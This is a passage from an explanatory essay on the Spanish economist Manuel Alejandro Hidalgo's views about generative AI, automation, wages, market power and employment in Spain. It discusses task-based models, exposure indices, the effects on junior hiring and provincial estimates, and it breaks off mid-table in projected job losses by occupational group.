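# Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo on generative AI, productivity and employment in Spain

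## Who Hidalgo is and what he argued about automation before ChatGPT

Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo Pérez is a Spanish economist who studies how technology changes jobs and wages. He teaches applied economics at Universidad Pablo de Olavide, a public university in Seville, and writes about the labour market for academic journals, newspapers and think tanks. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or other content on request) to a mass public. Hidalgo had already studied automation for years and had a fairly settled view of it. He thought machines would not leave the population without work but could push many people into worse jobs.

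Hidalgo finished his first degree in 1996, worked at Andalusia's statistical institute from 1997 to 1999 and has taught at Pablo de Olavide University since 1998. According to his university CV (Hidalgo Pérez, 2020), he received his doctorate in economics from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona in 2008 and became a *profesor contratado doctor*, a permanent post for lecturers with a doctorate, in 2011. He has also served as Andalusia's General Secretary for the Economy, according to the speakers' page of the *VII Employment Congress* (2024), a Basque event. Agenda Pública, a Spanish policy analysis site, describes him as its former economics editor beneath his 2024 essay *The Risks of the AI Revolution*. EsadeEcPol, the Esade business school's think tank, lists him on its *About us* page as senior fellow for digitalisation and the future of work. He is also a senior research fellow at the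 Elcano Royal Institute, another think tank, whose page *Manuel Hidalgo Pérez* lists his fields as labour markets, education, innovation and regional development.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each a single activity, and ask which of those tasks a machine can do rather than whether it can do the whole job. In *El problema es qué tipo de trabajo habrá y en qué condiciones*, a November 2026 interview with the magazine *Alternativas económicas*, Hidalgo gave the example of a journalist, who interviews people, uses audio and video software, looks for information, makes phone calls and writes.

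Another of her tasks is typing up recorded interviews. Speech-recognition software can do this, so it substitutes for her in that task. It also complements her skill at questioning people, which becomes more valuable when she no longer has to spend an afternoon typing up an hour with a good source. Both effects occur within one job, so "will AI replace journalists?" is hard to answer as it stands.

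Suppose typing takes up two hours of a journalist's eight-hour day. If software does the typing, a newspaper can get the same articles out of six hours of work. It could then let one journalist in four go, or keep everybody and produce a third more. The same technology could lead to either outcome, depending on how much more journalism readers and advertisers will pay for once it gets cheaper. Counting the tasks that software can do is therefore not enough to forecast jobs.

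Daron Acemoglu, Fredric Kong and Pascual Restrepo (2026) review the general version of this model in *Tasks at Work*. Every industry needs a set of tasks done, and employers assign each one either to workers of some skill level or to capital, meaning machines and software. They assign tasks by comparative advantage, that is, by who or what is relatively best at each one. Automation moves a task from workers to capital.

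An older and simpler idea came before it, and Hidalgo's early research belongs to that debate. Under the hypothesis of skill-biased technical change, new technology raises demand for educated workers relative to others. The literature began with work by Katz and Murphy and by Bound and Johnson in 1992, according to *Automation Trends and Labor Markets in Latin America*, and its basic assumption was that technology complements skilled labour. The standard model has just two kinds of worker, and it gives a formula for the skill premium, the ratio of the educated worker's wage to the less educated worker's:

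w_H / w_L = (A_H / A_L)^((σ − 1)/σ) × (H / L)^(−1/σ)

H and L are the numbers of educated and less educated workers, A_H and A_L are their productivities, and σ measures how readily employers can replace one kind with the other. When σ is 2, the premium rises by about 41 per cent if technology doubles the relative productivity of educated workers, and falls by about 29 per cent if universities double their relative number. If both happen, the premium stays the same.

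In Spain the education premium fell, contrary to what the hypothesis predicts. Hidalgo Pérez's CV lists a 2010 analysis of supply and demand behind the Spanish premium and a 2016 article, written with Florentino Felgueroso and Sergi Jiménez-Martín, on what its title calls the "puzzling fall" in the premium. The fall is puzzling because, if computers were making Spanish graduates more productive, their wage advantage should have grown, unless the supply of graduates outran employers' demand or something outside the model held their pay down. Another 2016 article, with José María Okean and Jesús Rodríguez-López, deals with labour demand and the adoption of information technology in Spain. Hidalgo therefore came to AI from data on wages and education in a country that the textbook account did not fit very well.

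Acemoglu and colleagues point out a deeper problem with the two-group model. In it, skill-biased change always raises the real wages of less skilled workers, even while it widens the gap between them and more skilled workers. More productive engineers, for example, raise total output and make an extra hour of unskilled labour more valuable. Technology in this model can only make a group better at its work, so nobody loses a task to a machine. In a model that includes tasks, a new machine can take over work that a group used to do and lower that group's pay.

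The task approach also explains job polarisation, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs grow while routine middle-paid jobs shrink. A task is routine when its steps are explicit enough to program, as with bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*, published by the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, summarises the economist David Autor's explanation. In his account, employers use technology to automate routine work in many middle-wage occupations, while the same technology complements better-paid workers, especially those with advanced credentials. Some displaced workers move into low-wage jobs and depress pay there, even though those jobs have not been automated. At a newspaper, for example, new equipment replaces the typesetter, benefits the editor and leaves the cleaner facing more competition for work. Hidalgo Pérez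 described the same pattern in his 2024 essay as the background to AI.

Skill-biased change and polarisation put different workers at risk. Under skill-biased change, more education always gives better protection, but under polarisation a clerk in the middle of the pay scale may be in more danger than a less educated cleaner at the bottom.

### *El empleo del futuro*

In September 2018, the Barcelona publisher Deusto brought out Hidalgo's book for general readers, *El empleo del futuro* ("The employment of the future"). He started from the fear of technological unemployment, which is lasting unemployment that occurs when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. According to Deusto's synopsis of Hidalgo (2018), this is not inevitable, because although technology eliminates many occupations, history shows that it ends up creating more jobs than it destroys.

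José Manuel Iglesias Granda's review in the Jesuit journal *Razón y Fe*, *El empleo del futuro* (2020), describes the argument more fully. By his account, Hidalgo wanted to put into perspective the pessimistic views he believed had taken over the debate, and found no historical basis for the idea that machines would replace people wholesale. Work has changed a great deal since the first Industrial Revolution, but people have remained central to the economy. The book opens with that history, then covers the changes under way in 2018, followed by new forms of employment and the challenges they bring.

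Hidalgo's view was a common one. Josep Pijoan-Mas (2017) summed up 150 years of technological change in much the same way in *Cambio Tecnológico y el Futuro del Empleo*, a talk he gave that April. He said that it had caused no net destruction of jobs and that employment had moved towards sectors where productivity grows more slowly. This movement helps explain why there was no net loss. When machines make a product cheaply, fewer people work on making it, but customers spend the money they save on other things. Machines do many of these badly, haircuts and nursing for example, so people are still employed to do them.

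That is also where the historical argument is most open to doubt. Two centuries of data can show that displaced workers found such places in the past, but not that every future technology will leave them free. A machine that could do nearly every task would be a different case from the loom or the spreadsheet. Pijoan-Mas himself qualified the reassuring record with geographical evidence on robots in the 1990s and 2000s. Equitable Growth's summary of Autor's work describes an "automation-reinstatement race", in which automation takes tasks away from workers while new kinds of work bring them back in. Hidalgo's 2018 forecast amounts to expecting new work to keep up with automation, which the historical record supported but did not guarantee.

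Hidalgo did not expect everyone to benefit from digital change. Iglesias Granda calls him a techno-optimist but not a naive one, and says he insisted that it need not be neutral for workers and could in many cases speed up the deterioration of their working conditions. He saw a divide between those who manage to take part in digitalisation and those who don't. He also thought that digital platforms, outsourcing and market power could break down the welfare state and rights that workers had already won. Unemployment figures can miss these losses because workers can suffer them while still employed.

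His remedy was largely political. He argued that politics should steer technological progress and defend workers' rights, and he urged governments to legislate quickly to protect workers against large employers, because the new situation left workers extremely vulnerable. Deusto's synopsis adds practical advice on how individuals can stay employable and how companies should prepare.

Iglesias Granda accepted most of the diagnosis but objected to the remedy. He thought Hidalgo had overlooked that big business has total control of the digital transformation and obviously no interest in those political changes. He therefore found the call to move forward for everyone's benefit somewhat hollow, and asked whom it was addressed to and whether the people with the power to steer things want to. Those are fair questions for any book that ends by asking politicians to act, but they bear only on whether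 anyone will carry out the remedy. Hidalgo could be wrong about the politics and right about the number of jobs, in which case there would be plenty of work on poor terms. "Total control" is also a strong claim, and Iglesias Granda asserts it in a short notice without arguing for it.

### Who stays in routine work

Hidalgo's academic work also distinguishes, more precisely, between those who get aboard and those who stay behind. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, the journal *Economia Politica* published *The effect of early automation on the wage distribution*, which he wrote with Benedetto Molinari (Hidalgo-Pérez and Molinari, 2022). Economists agreed that automation had reduced employment in routine jobs, but they were still arguing about what it had done to wages, and the paper took up that question. It looked at the United States in the 1990s, when pay differences among low earners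 narrowed, and asked through which channel automation had contributed.

The obvious channel is price, because computers do routine tasks cheaply and employers therefore pay people less to do them. Many routine workers earn somewhat more than the lowest-paid workers, so the gap between the two groups narrows as routine wages fall. The other possible channel is composition, in which pay for a given task and skill stays the same but a different mix of people does the work.

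To tell these apart, Hidalgo-Pérez and Molinari used counterfactual quantile regressions. An ordinary regression estimates how workers' characteristics are related to the average wage. A quantile regression estimates this relationship at chosen points of the wage distribution, such as the median or the wage that nine in ten workers exceed. Researchers can use those estimates to construct the wage distribution that would have resulted if the workforce had changed as it did but the pay for each characteristic had stayed at its old level. Comparing this distribution with the real one shows how much of the change in wages came from changes in the pay for each characteristic and how much from changes in the composition of the workforce. They also separated pay gaps between groups of workers from pay gaps within each group.

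Hidalgo-Pérez and Molinari found that wage gaps among low earners narrowed because wages had become more alike among the workers who performed tasks that technology could take over. Lower prices for those tasks did not explain the narrowing.

Their model offers a possible reason. In it, workers differ in skill, choose their occupation, and bear a cost if they learn to operate the new technology. New technology aimed at routine tasks changes who finds it worthwhile to stay in routine work, which narrows the range of skill among those who remain and therefore the range of their wages. For example, if five routine workers earn 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 dollars an hour, and the top two learn the new system and move to better jobs, the ratio of the highest routine wage to the lowest falls from 1.8 to 1.4, although no employer has changed what anyone gets for routine work. If employers had instead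 cut the rate for routine tasks by a tenth, all five would have earned less and the ratio would still be 1.8.

In the January 2015 version of *Learning New Technology*, Hidalgo and Molinari reported that changes in the pay gap between tasks that technology complements and tasks that it replaces had only a negligible effect on inequality among low-wage workers. They wrote that this "casts some doubt" on theories in which routine-replacing technology affects inequality through employers' demand for labour. The November 2015 version described the comparison as one between replaceable tasks and tasks that technology leaves alone, and again found that the gap played a negligible part. They also showed that in their model technology can reduce inequality in some circumstances and increase it in others while the pay gaps between groups stay fixed, because the average skill in each group shifts.

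The result is limited to one country, one decade and the lower part of the pay scale, and the technology was the office computer. The regressions establish that routine workers' wages grew more alike. The model explains this by learning costs, which fits the evidence, but other explanations could fit it too. A rising minimum wage, for example, also makes low wages more alike. Still, the finding is a reason for caution in reading wage statistics after a wave of automation, because a group can become more equal by the usual measure even when the workers left in it are no better off, like the three who stayed behind in the example.

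Since ChatGPT appeared, Hidalgo has discussed generative AI mainly in the February 2024 essay in Agenda Pública, a 2024 article in the Basque economics journal *Ekonomiaz*, a 2026 Esade report on productivity and the November 2026 interview in *Alternativas económicas*. Non-subscribers can read only the interview's introduction and first answer. He has also written a weekly column for the business newspaper *Cinco Días*.

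## How he expects AI to change jobs, pay and profits

In a February 2024 essay for Agenda Pública on the risks of AI, Hidalgo warned that the effects of any new technology are hard to foresee. He wrote that skilled workers had done well out of earlier technologies. In most developed economies their wages had kept rising while those of unskilled workers stagnated or fell, so education had worked as a kind of insurance. He thought AI could reduce the range of work in which even skilled workers feel safe, because it was starting to do things that had looked like science fiction ten years earlier.

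Hidalgo argued that AI destroys jobs when it can perform their main tasks, but also raises productivity, which helps to create other jobs. He therefore expected it to redistribute income far more than to create "an army of unemployed", and he named inequality, rather than technological unemployment, as the main thing to watch.

Hidalgo didn't state one step in this reasoning, that the people who lose the old jobs often don't get the new ones. A fifty-year-old translator whose agency switches to software probably won't become a data engineer, but she may well find work in a shop for less money.

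### Profits, market power and democracy

Besides wages, Hidalgo saw a second source of inequality in the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital. When competition is strong, rivals undercut any company that charges far more than its costs. Hidalgo argued that recent technology, including AI, had made it easier for a few companies to dominate their markets and raise their margins, and he expected margins to rise further. He based this on the economist Jan Eeckhout's book *The Profit Paradox*. In Hidalgo's summary, growing market power has concentrated profits in the corporations that generate new technologies, which has increased inequality beyond the effect of skilled workers' rising relative pay.

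A standard formula shows how market power cuts into pay. A company that keeps its costs down hires until the wage equals the cost of making one more unit multiplied by the number of units an extra worker adds. It follows that

workers' share of sales = α / μ

Here μ is the markup, the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit, and α is the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1 per cent more labour. If α is 0.6 and the markup rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the workers' share falls from 50 to 40 per cent, even if they are just as productive as before.

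Eeckhout's evidence, as Hidalgo describes it, comes from the decades before generative AI, so applying it to AI companies is a forecast. If a few developers can charge high prices, they keep most of the gains, but if competition forces prices down, the gains would go to the companies that use AI or to their customers. Amor, Figueroa and colleagues, in *Labor market and productivity in the era of artificial intelligence*, share Hidalgo's worry but expect a wider group to benefit. They expect profits to concentrate in companies and regions with greater technological capacity, which would include heavy users of AI as well as its makers. Hidalgo could also argue that workers may lose even when AI is cheap, because companies stop paying people for tasks that software takes over.

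He also worried about politics. He wrote that never before had so few companies controlled the supply of a frontier technology, though he did not compare AI with earlier cases such as oil or railways. Citing a European Parliament briefing, he added that AI could help citizens understand politics and help politicians make better-informed policy, but could also spread enough false information to manipulate public opinion. These dangers need different remedies, because breaking up the largest AI companies would spread control more widely but would not stop people from using chatbots to write propaganda.

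Hidalgo Pérez wanted governments to regulate AI without losing its benefits. He called for research into how technology can support human creativity and collaboration, especially in low- and medium-skilled jobs, and for policies that monitor the pace of automation, help displaced workers move to other jobs and promote education and training. He also asked for transparent governance with public participation. Most of these proposals deal with workers. They include no merger control or other competition policy and no tax on exceptional profits, which is odd given how much of the essay concerns market power. If his general call for regulation is meant to cover these measures, it is hard to tell what he would have a government do.

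### When a job survives

By November 2026 Hidalgo was using AI every day to write reports and prepare classes, according to Alternativas económicas. When the magazine's interviewer asked what anyone will need people for, he said that technology automates some of a job's tasks or makes them easier, but a person still has to combine them into a finished product. If AI does practically all the tasks, he said, the job can disappear, as jobs have before and will again.

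According to the magazine's introduction, he believes there will still be jobs, though they may not be better ones. He thinks some workers may end up in worse-paid occupations, and that young people in particular risk losing opportunities to learn.

Much of this was already in the 2024 essay, including the expectation that AI would destroy jobs whose main tasks it could perform. His discussion of the person who combines the tasks is new, as is his concern for the young. In the 2024 essay he divided workers by skill and did not discuss beginners. He does not mention market power or democracy in the free opening, which is too short to show whether he still gives them the same weight.

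Much depends on how many tasks AI takes over. In an invented example, a travel agency employs ten people, who each spend 40 hours a week on the same ten tasks, four hours on each. AI takes over three of the tasks: writing confirmations, comparing fares and translating hotel descriptions. Each employee has 28 hours of work left, and somebody still has to fit the parts of each holiday together. The agency can keep all ten people busy if customers buy about 43 per cent more trips.

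If AI takes over nine tasks and leaves only the conversation with the customer, each trip needs a tenth of the labour it used to, so the agency would have to sell ten times as many trips to keep everyone. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the work, sales must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep employment level, and that factor climbs steeply as *s* approaches one. Sales need to grow less if employees have to check the AI's work and fit it together. If this takes a quarter of the time that the nine tasks used to take, each employee has 13 hours of work instead of four, and sales need only roughly triple.

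Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, a fairly direct test of whether that person is still necessary. They give AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, real projects of the kind that clients pay freelancers for, and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent and two other leading models scored about 21 per cent.

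The rise matters more than it may seem, because somebody has to check the agent's work. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours and checking the agent's version takes one. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, checking everything and redoing the failures takes an average of 10.75 hours per project, longer than without the agent. At 41.3 per cent it takes about 6.9 hours, a saving of nearly a third. The agent saves time once the success rate exceeds 10 per cent, which the best models passed within about a year.

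But a freelance project comes with a brief, so somebody has already decided what to make. Many employees spend much of their time working that out, and they are also responsible for the result. Antonio Cabrales, an economist at Carlos III University in Madrid, points out in *El impacto de la IA generativa en el trabajo y la educación* (2026) that employers may keep a person in charge for this reason even when they could technically do without one. He draws on a database by Shao and colleagues with ratings of 844 tasks from 104 occupations. Workers welcomed the automation of about 46 per cent of the tasks but tended to want more human control than experts thought necessary.

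Hidalgo said that a job can disappear when AI does nearly everything in it, so the index does not refute him. It suggests that more jobs could meet that condition, and sooner, than anyone could have shown in 2024. His rule explains either outcome for a given job, but using it to forecast employment would require knowing how many jobs are close to the nine-task case. He gives no figure for that in the essay or in the free part of the interview.

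### What history supports

Hidalgo based his expectations for total employment on the past, and the long record supports him. BBVA Research (2026), the economics department of the bank BBVA, reports that income per head in the United States and Europe multiplied almost ninefold between 1900 and 2018, while unemployment rates showed no long-run trend. In Spain between 1900 and 2000, employment grew by 1.1 per cent a year, the same rate as the labour force, and productivity grew by 2.2 per cent a year. Over the century, the number of people in work roughly tripled, and each produced nearly nine times as much. People also took part of the gain as shorter working hours.

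An average over a century can hide a very bad decade, though, and a decade is about a quarter of a working life. Rafael Doménech, an economist at BBVA Research, accepts the historical argument but warns in *IA y empleo, ¿señales tempranas de ajuste?* (2026) that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies and reaches cognitive tasks that used to protect many white-collar jobs. Hidalgo has used history in two ways that are in some tension. He opened the 2024 essay by saying that history shows how hard it is to foresee a technology's consequences, and later gave the historical record as a reason not to overreact.

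Spanish figures so far are mostly consistent with his view. BBVA Research and Fedea, a Madrid research foundation, have found no job losses from AI, and the occupations most exposed to it have grown faster than average since 2022, according to Diario Sabemos' *La IA no destruye empleo en España por ahora* (2026). The Bank of Spain found that AI had not changed employment at 89 per cent of companies, as reported in Qué!'s *IA y empleo en España* (2026). Neither result rules out an effect, because exposed occupations might have grown even faster without AI, and companies that barely use it have had no reason to change their staffing.

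Technology companies are the exception. Doménech reports that programming and IT consultancy lost 23,400 workers in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and telecommunications lost 11,800. He does not think this is the start of technological unemployment. Employment in information and communications was still 36.6 per cent above its level at the end of 2019, compared with 11.6 per cent for the whole economy, so companies may have hired too many people after the pandemic. Output per hour in the sector had hardly risen since 2019, though one would expect it to rise if AI were doing the missing workers' jobs. And in finance, which is about as exposed to AI, employment grew by 10.3 per cent in a year.

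It may be too early to see AI's effects on employment in Spain. Only 21.1 per cent of Spanish companies with ten or more employees used AI in the first quarter of 2025, up from 12.4 per cent in 2023, according to Funcas (2026), the savings banks' research foundation. Funcas expects the effects on employment to become visible in the next few years. A large net loss of jobs would contradict Hidalgo's expectation, but he could still reply that his main claim was that AI will affect the pay of far more people than will lose their jobs to it. Evidence from the United States gives this some support. Pommer (2026) of the European Central Bank found that, from 2019 to 2025, AI widened the gap in US employment growth between occupations at high and low risk of substitution, and described the result as a reallocation of jobs.

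### Whose pay rises

Several workplace experiments posed an early challenge to Hidalgo's forecast of rising inequality by suggesting that AI helps weaker workers most. Toni Roldán-Monés, the director of Hidalgo's think tank EsadeEcPol, reviewed some of them in *¿Acabará la IA generativa con la clase media?* in November 2024. He describes one in which researchers from Harvard and other universities randomly assigned ChatGPT to some of more than 700 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who worked on 18 typical consulting tasks. AI raised productivity in many tasks, and the consultants who had started out less productive improved more. It made no difference in many others, such as calculations and more complex work.

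Cabrales reports a similar pattern from a randomised trial with maths tutors for disadvantaged American pupils. The software suggested questions and explanations to the tutors during live sessions. It raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by about four percentage points overall, and by about nine among pupils whose tutors had started with lower ratings.

AI could narrow pay gaps if employers pay people according to what they produce and the results hold outside the experiments. Universidad Católica de Chile's *IA y empleo* raises the same possibility in discussing another experiment, but warns that the experiment's setting was narrow and its effects short-term. In his essay, Hidalgo expected AI to threaten skilled workers and also to speed up job polarisation, in which high-paid work grows. These expectations seem to conflict, because if AI cuts into the advantage of lawyers and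 programmers, the gap between them and cleaners could shrink.

Data from the wider labour market point towards more inequality, at least between juniors and seniors. Mireia Giné, José Azar and Javier Sanz-Espín studied American pay from the release of ChatGPT to 2026. According to IESE's *Cómo la IA reduce los salarios y la movilidad laboral* (2025, updated October 2026), pay in the sectors most exposed to AI fell by about 7.5 per cent in junior posts and 3.2 per cent in mid-level ones, and held steady in senior posts. Older workers in junior posts lost out too, so low rank mattered more than youth. People in these sectors also changed employers less often, which suggests that they had fewer good offers elsewhere. That makes it harder to negotiate a rise, so employers may be gaining power over workers as well as the power over customers that Hidalgo wrote about.

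The experiments and the pay data can both be right. In an experiment, people get a tool and all keep their jobs. Suppose a novice writes four reports a day and an expert eight, and with AI they write eight and ten. The novice's output rises from half the expert's to four-fifths. But if the expert can hand the simple reports to an AI agent and check them herself, the employer may not want the novice at all. In theoretical work that IESE summarises, Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs similarly conclude that as AI becomes more autonomous, it is most likely to replace workers with less knowledge, while those with more knowledge always benefit. Most of the experiments with hopeful results tested AI as an assistant. Roldán-Monés expected AI to remain mainly an assistant, but called this an intuition based on what the technology could do in 2024.

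AI's effect on a job also depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson, whose work Cabrales sets out, assume that a worker must be able to do every task that remains. If software removes the hardest task, more people qualify and pay tends to fall, as happened to taxi drivers when satellite navigation made their knowledge of the streets less valuable. If it removes the easy tasks, fewer people qualify, so pay may rise while employment shrinks. Cabrales gives architects as an example. At the invented travel agency, losing three simple tasks could therefore raise the remaining staff's pay and make it harder for a school-leaver to get a job there.

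Hidalgo's argument includes profits, so he can also reply that total inequality could rise even if pay gaps among workers narrowed, because owners could take a larger share of income.

### The missing first job

The strongest support for Hidalgo's newer worry comes from evidence on first jobs. Cabrales argues that generative AI favours senior workers over junior ones. His main evidence is a 2025 study of résumés and job advertisements by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who treated companies as adopters of generative AI if they had advertised for staff to integrate it. Junior employment at these companies fell by nearly 10 per cent within about two years, while senior employment stayed fairly stable. The companies mostly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more of them. Doménech describes the same pattern among Americans aged 22 to 24. Their employment in the most exposed sectors fell by around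 12 per cent after adjustment for other factors, but he cautions that AI may not be the cause.

Spanish evidence is thinner and comes largely from technology. Job offers for junior programmers fell by about 33 per cent, according to Qué!'s *IA y empleo España* (2026). In Barcelona's technology sector, junior offers fell by 27 per cent in 2025 while mid-level offers grew by 21.7 per cent and senior offers by 15 per cent, according to Diari Catalunya's *Artificial intelligence reduces job offers for junior profiles in Barcelona*. A correction after too much hiring could explain a general fall, but it is harder to see why it would affect only beginners. Outside technology, the evidence is mainly testimony. At a Barcelona business event, companies and employers' associations said that AI was shutting young people out before it destroyed jobs, according to Alternativas económicas' *La IA frena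 el primer empleo* (2026). Mateos (2026), writing in the newspaper *Expansión*, found that large Spanish companies still want juniors but expect them to arrive with specialised skills, so jobs in which people learned by working are disappearing.

Companies that expect AI to take over beginners' tasks soon may also put off hiring now to avoid paying for dismissals later. Cabrales takes this point from Hosseini and Lichtinger, and it suggests that the effect should be stronger where dismissal is expensive. He considers Spain especially vulnerable because its young people already struggle to find work. Unemployment among under-25s was 25.42 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, even though the economy was doing very well. When first jobs are scarce, people with prestigious degrees and good contacts also have an advantage.

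Hidalgo's 2024 policy list fits this poorly, because its help for displaced workers does nothing for people no company has hired yet. His call for education and training is broad enough to include beginners, but it lacks detail, which Cabrales supplies. Cabrales recommends more apprenticeships and dual vocational training, which combines classes with paid work, possibly with incentives for employers tied to accredited training plans. He also wants schools and universities to use AI to give students more of the guided practice they once got in their first job. But apprenticeships depend on companies willing to take beginners, and those companies now have less routine work to give them.

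## Which Spanish workers he finds most exposed

In *Percepción y disrupción*, published in *Ekonomiaz*, Hidalgo Pérez (2024) examined how exposed Spanish workers are to generative AI and what the public thinks of it. An occupation's exposure is the degree to which AI could perform or assist its tasks. The article is his most detailed attempt to work out which workers the technology will affect.

He used a new national survey conducted for the article and the Basque part of the 2023 *Encuesta de Condiciones de Vida*, Spain's official living-conditions survey, which covers household income, education and work. With data like these, a researcher can give each respondent the exposure score of their occupation and then compare groups. In the article's abstract, Hidalgo does not name the score he used or explain how he assigned it.

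He found that exposure varies by gender, education and sector, and concluded that the Basque Country needs specific strategies to limit the harm to its labour market. The abstract contains no figures and does not identify the most exposed groups. Other researchers' estimates for Spain are fairly clear about education but less clear about gender.

### Why education may protect less

Hidalgo started from skill-biased technical change, the hypothesis that technology favours educated workers. He argued that generative AI challenges this hypothesis because AI can carry out complex cognitive tasks. A chatbot, for example, can draft an interpretation of a company's accounts, whereas a spreadsheet adds them up and leaves the interpretation to an accountant with a degree.

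Jimeno and Lamo (2024) also discuss how robotics and AI could change the earlier pattern, in which new machines complemented skilled workers more than unskilled ones.

High exposure among graduates doesn't by itself contradict the old hypothesis. If demand for legal work grows faster than AI reduces the labour needed to do it, law firms will want more lawyers, and technology will have favoured the educated once again. The hypothesis fails only if AI takes over so much of graduates' work that employers want fewer of them relative to other workers. Researchers can't tell from exposure scores which of these outcomes will happen.

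### How an exposure index works

The American researchers Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans developed one widely used measure, the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE). Hidalgo does not mention it in his abstract. Rodríguez-Fernández writes in *Inteligencia artificial y mercado de trabajo en España* that the index combines ten capabilities of AI systems, such as language modelling and image generation, with the abilities that each occupation requires according to O*NET, an American database of occupations.

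The researchers first rate how relevant AI's capabilities are to each human ability. They then average these ratings for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in it. In simplified form:

exposure = Σ (importance of ability × AI's relevance to it) / Σ (importance of ability)

As an invented example with only three abilities, suppose AI's relevance is 0.9 for reading, 0.6 for speaking and 0.1 for manual dexterity. Their importance is 5, 4 and 1 for a hotel receptionist, so her exposure is (4.5 + 2.4 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.70. For a cleaner at the same hotel, their importance is 1, 1 and 8, so the cleaner's exposure is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 10 = 0.23.

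The receptionist would score 0.70 whether the hotel was about to replace her with a check-in screen or give her a translation app that let her help more guests. The score does not mean that software could do 70 per cent of her work, or that she has a 70 per cent chance of losing her job.

In the index, exposure rises with an occupation's median wage and the education it requires. The most exposed workers are highly qualified office workers, whereas earlier automation mainly threatened manual and routine jobs. This supports Hidalgo's argument that AI has reached the work of educated people, but it does not show that they will be worse off.

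Other researchers start with the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues, whose 2024 article in *Science* Rodríguez-Fernández also summarises, had people and GPT-4 judge whether language models could affect each task. About 80 per cent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, but only about 19 per cent could see more than half affected. Both figures come from the same ratings, so a figure for "exposed workers" means little without its threshold.

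In 2024 the OECD classed 27.4 per cent of Spain's workforce as exposed, slightly above the 26 per cent average for its mostly rich member countries. It considered only 5.9 per cent to be at real risk of automation, about half the average of 12 per cent. Rodríguez-Fernández attributes the low figure to the large share of tasks that involve dealing with people, physical work or creativity.

### Women, office work and the provinces

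International comparisons mostly find women more exposed. According to El Plural's *La brecha de género de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a report on 141 economies found that women are more exposed in nine out of ten countries because more women work in administrative and office jobs. Mestre Gascon, Naya Pons and colleagues (2025) cite an International Labour Organization (ILO) estimate that women are two to three times as likely as men to work in occupations that generative AI could largely automate.

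But they also cite an OECD report that found similar average exposure for women and men. The two results are compatible because many women do clerical work, which AI may take over, while many men work in technical professions, which AI may complement. An index that treats both kinds of exposure alike can give the two groups the same average even if women's jobs are at greater risk. In Spain, women also tend to choose university degrees that lead to less exposed work, though those degrees bring smaller pay gains. An average for women therefore combines jobs, such as secretary and nurse, that may be in very different positions.

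Mestre Gascon and colleagues estimated exposure by sex in every Spanish province. Their provincial employment data classify workers by industry rather than occupation, so they converted occupational scores into industry scores. They based these mainly on a study by Tomlinson and colleagues of more than 200,000 work-related conversations with Microsoft's AI assistant. They gave each industry a factor between 0.06 and 0.30, with farming and fishing near the bottom and computing, telecommunications and engineering at the top. For each province, they multiplied employment in each industry by its factor, added up the results and divided by total employment.

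Suppose a province has 100,000 workers, of whom 20,000 work in an industry with a factor of 0.30 and 80,000 in one with a factor of 0.06. Multiplying each group by its factor gives 6,000 + 4,800 = 10,800, so the province's exposure is 10.8 per cent. No province can score below 6 or above 30 per cent, because the researchers chose factors within those limits. The ranking of provinces is more informative than their exposure levels, and it mostly reflects which industries each province has.

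Using employment data for 2021 and 2022, they found that exposure was higher in provinces with many advanced services, such as Madrid, Barcelona and Málaga, and lower where farming or traditional industry matters more. The OECD's regional figures show a similar pattern, with 36.6 per cent of workers exposed in the Madrid region and 19.6 per cent in Castilla-La Mancha. Women's exposure was slightly higher than men's in almost every territory.

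That small gap could be an underestimate. The industry method gives a mining company's male miners and the women in its accounts office the same low factor, although AI can do much more of the accounting work than of the mining. The method can also overstate exposure, since it gives a software company's cleaners the same high factor as its programmers. Hidalgo's data on individuals could in principle avoid both errors, because a researcher can use it to score people by the work they do rather than by their employer's industry.

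Barcelona's chamber of commerce (Cambra de Barcelona, 2026) has studied the gender gap in Catalonia. It draws on earlier research in which women are overrepresented in administration, services and management, while men predominate in less exposed technical and industrial fields. It adds that fewer women study science and engineering or take advanced digital training, which could make it harder for them to adapt. The chamber agrees with Hidalgo that gender matters, but its account partly conflicts with the provincial study, in which some technical fields are the most exposed. "Technical" work includes both electricians and programmers, whom AI affects very differently.

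### Two million jobs

Rodríguez-Fernández went beyond measuring exposure and tried to estimate how many Spanish jobs AI could eliminate. His 2026 paper for Funcas gives a central range of 1.7 to 2.3 million jobs lost between 2025 and 2035, before counting any new jobs. Almost 22.5 million people were in work in Spain at the end of 2025.

He adapted the AIOE to Spain by matching American occupations to international categories, and those categories to Spanish occupations. He then cut the scores by 18 per cent to allow for errors in the matching and differences between the two labour markets, an adjustment he describes as his own assumption. In his model, occupational groups with a score above 0.35 lose jobs, those between 0.15 and 0.35 become more productive without losing jobs, and those below 0.15 are unaffected.

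| Occupational group | People employed | Exposure score | Gross losses by 2035 | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 870,000 | 0.52 | 150,000 | 17% |
| Professionals and scientists | 4,350,000 | 0.63 | 906,000 | 21% |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 2,900,000 | 0.55 | 527,000 | 18% |
| Accounting and clerical staff | 2,100,000 | 0.60 | 417,000 | 20% |
| Service and shop workers | 4,050,000 | 0.20 | none | – |
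| Elementary occupations | 3,780,000 | 0.08 | none | – |

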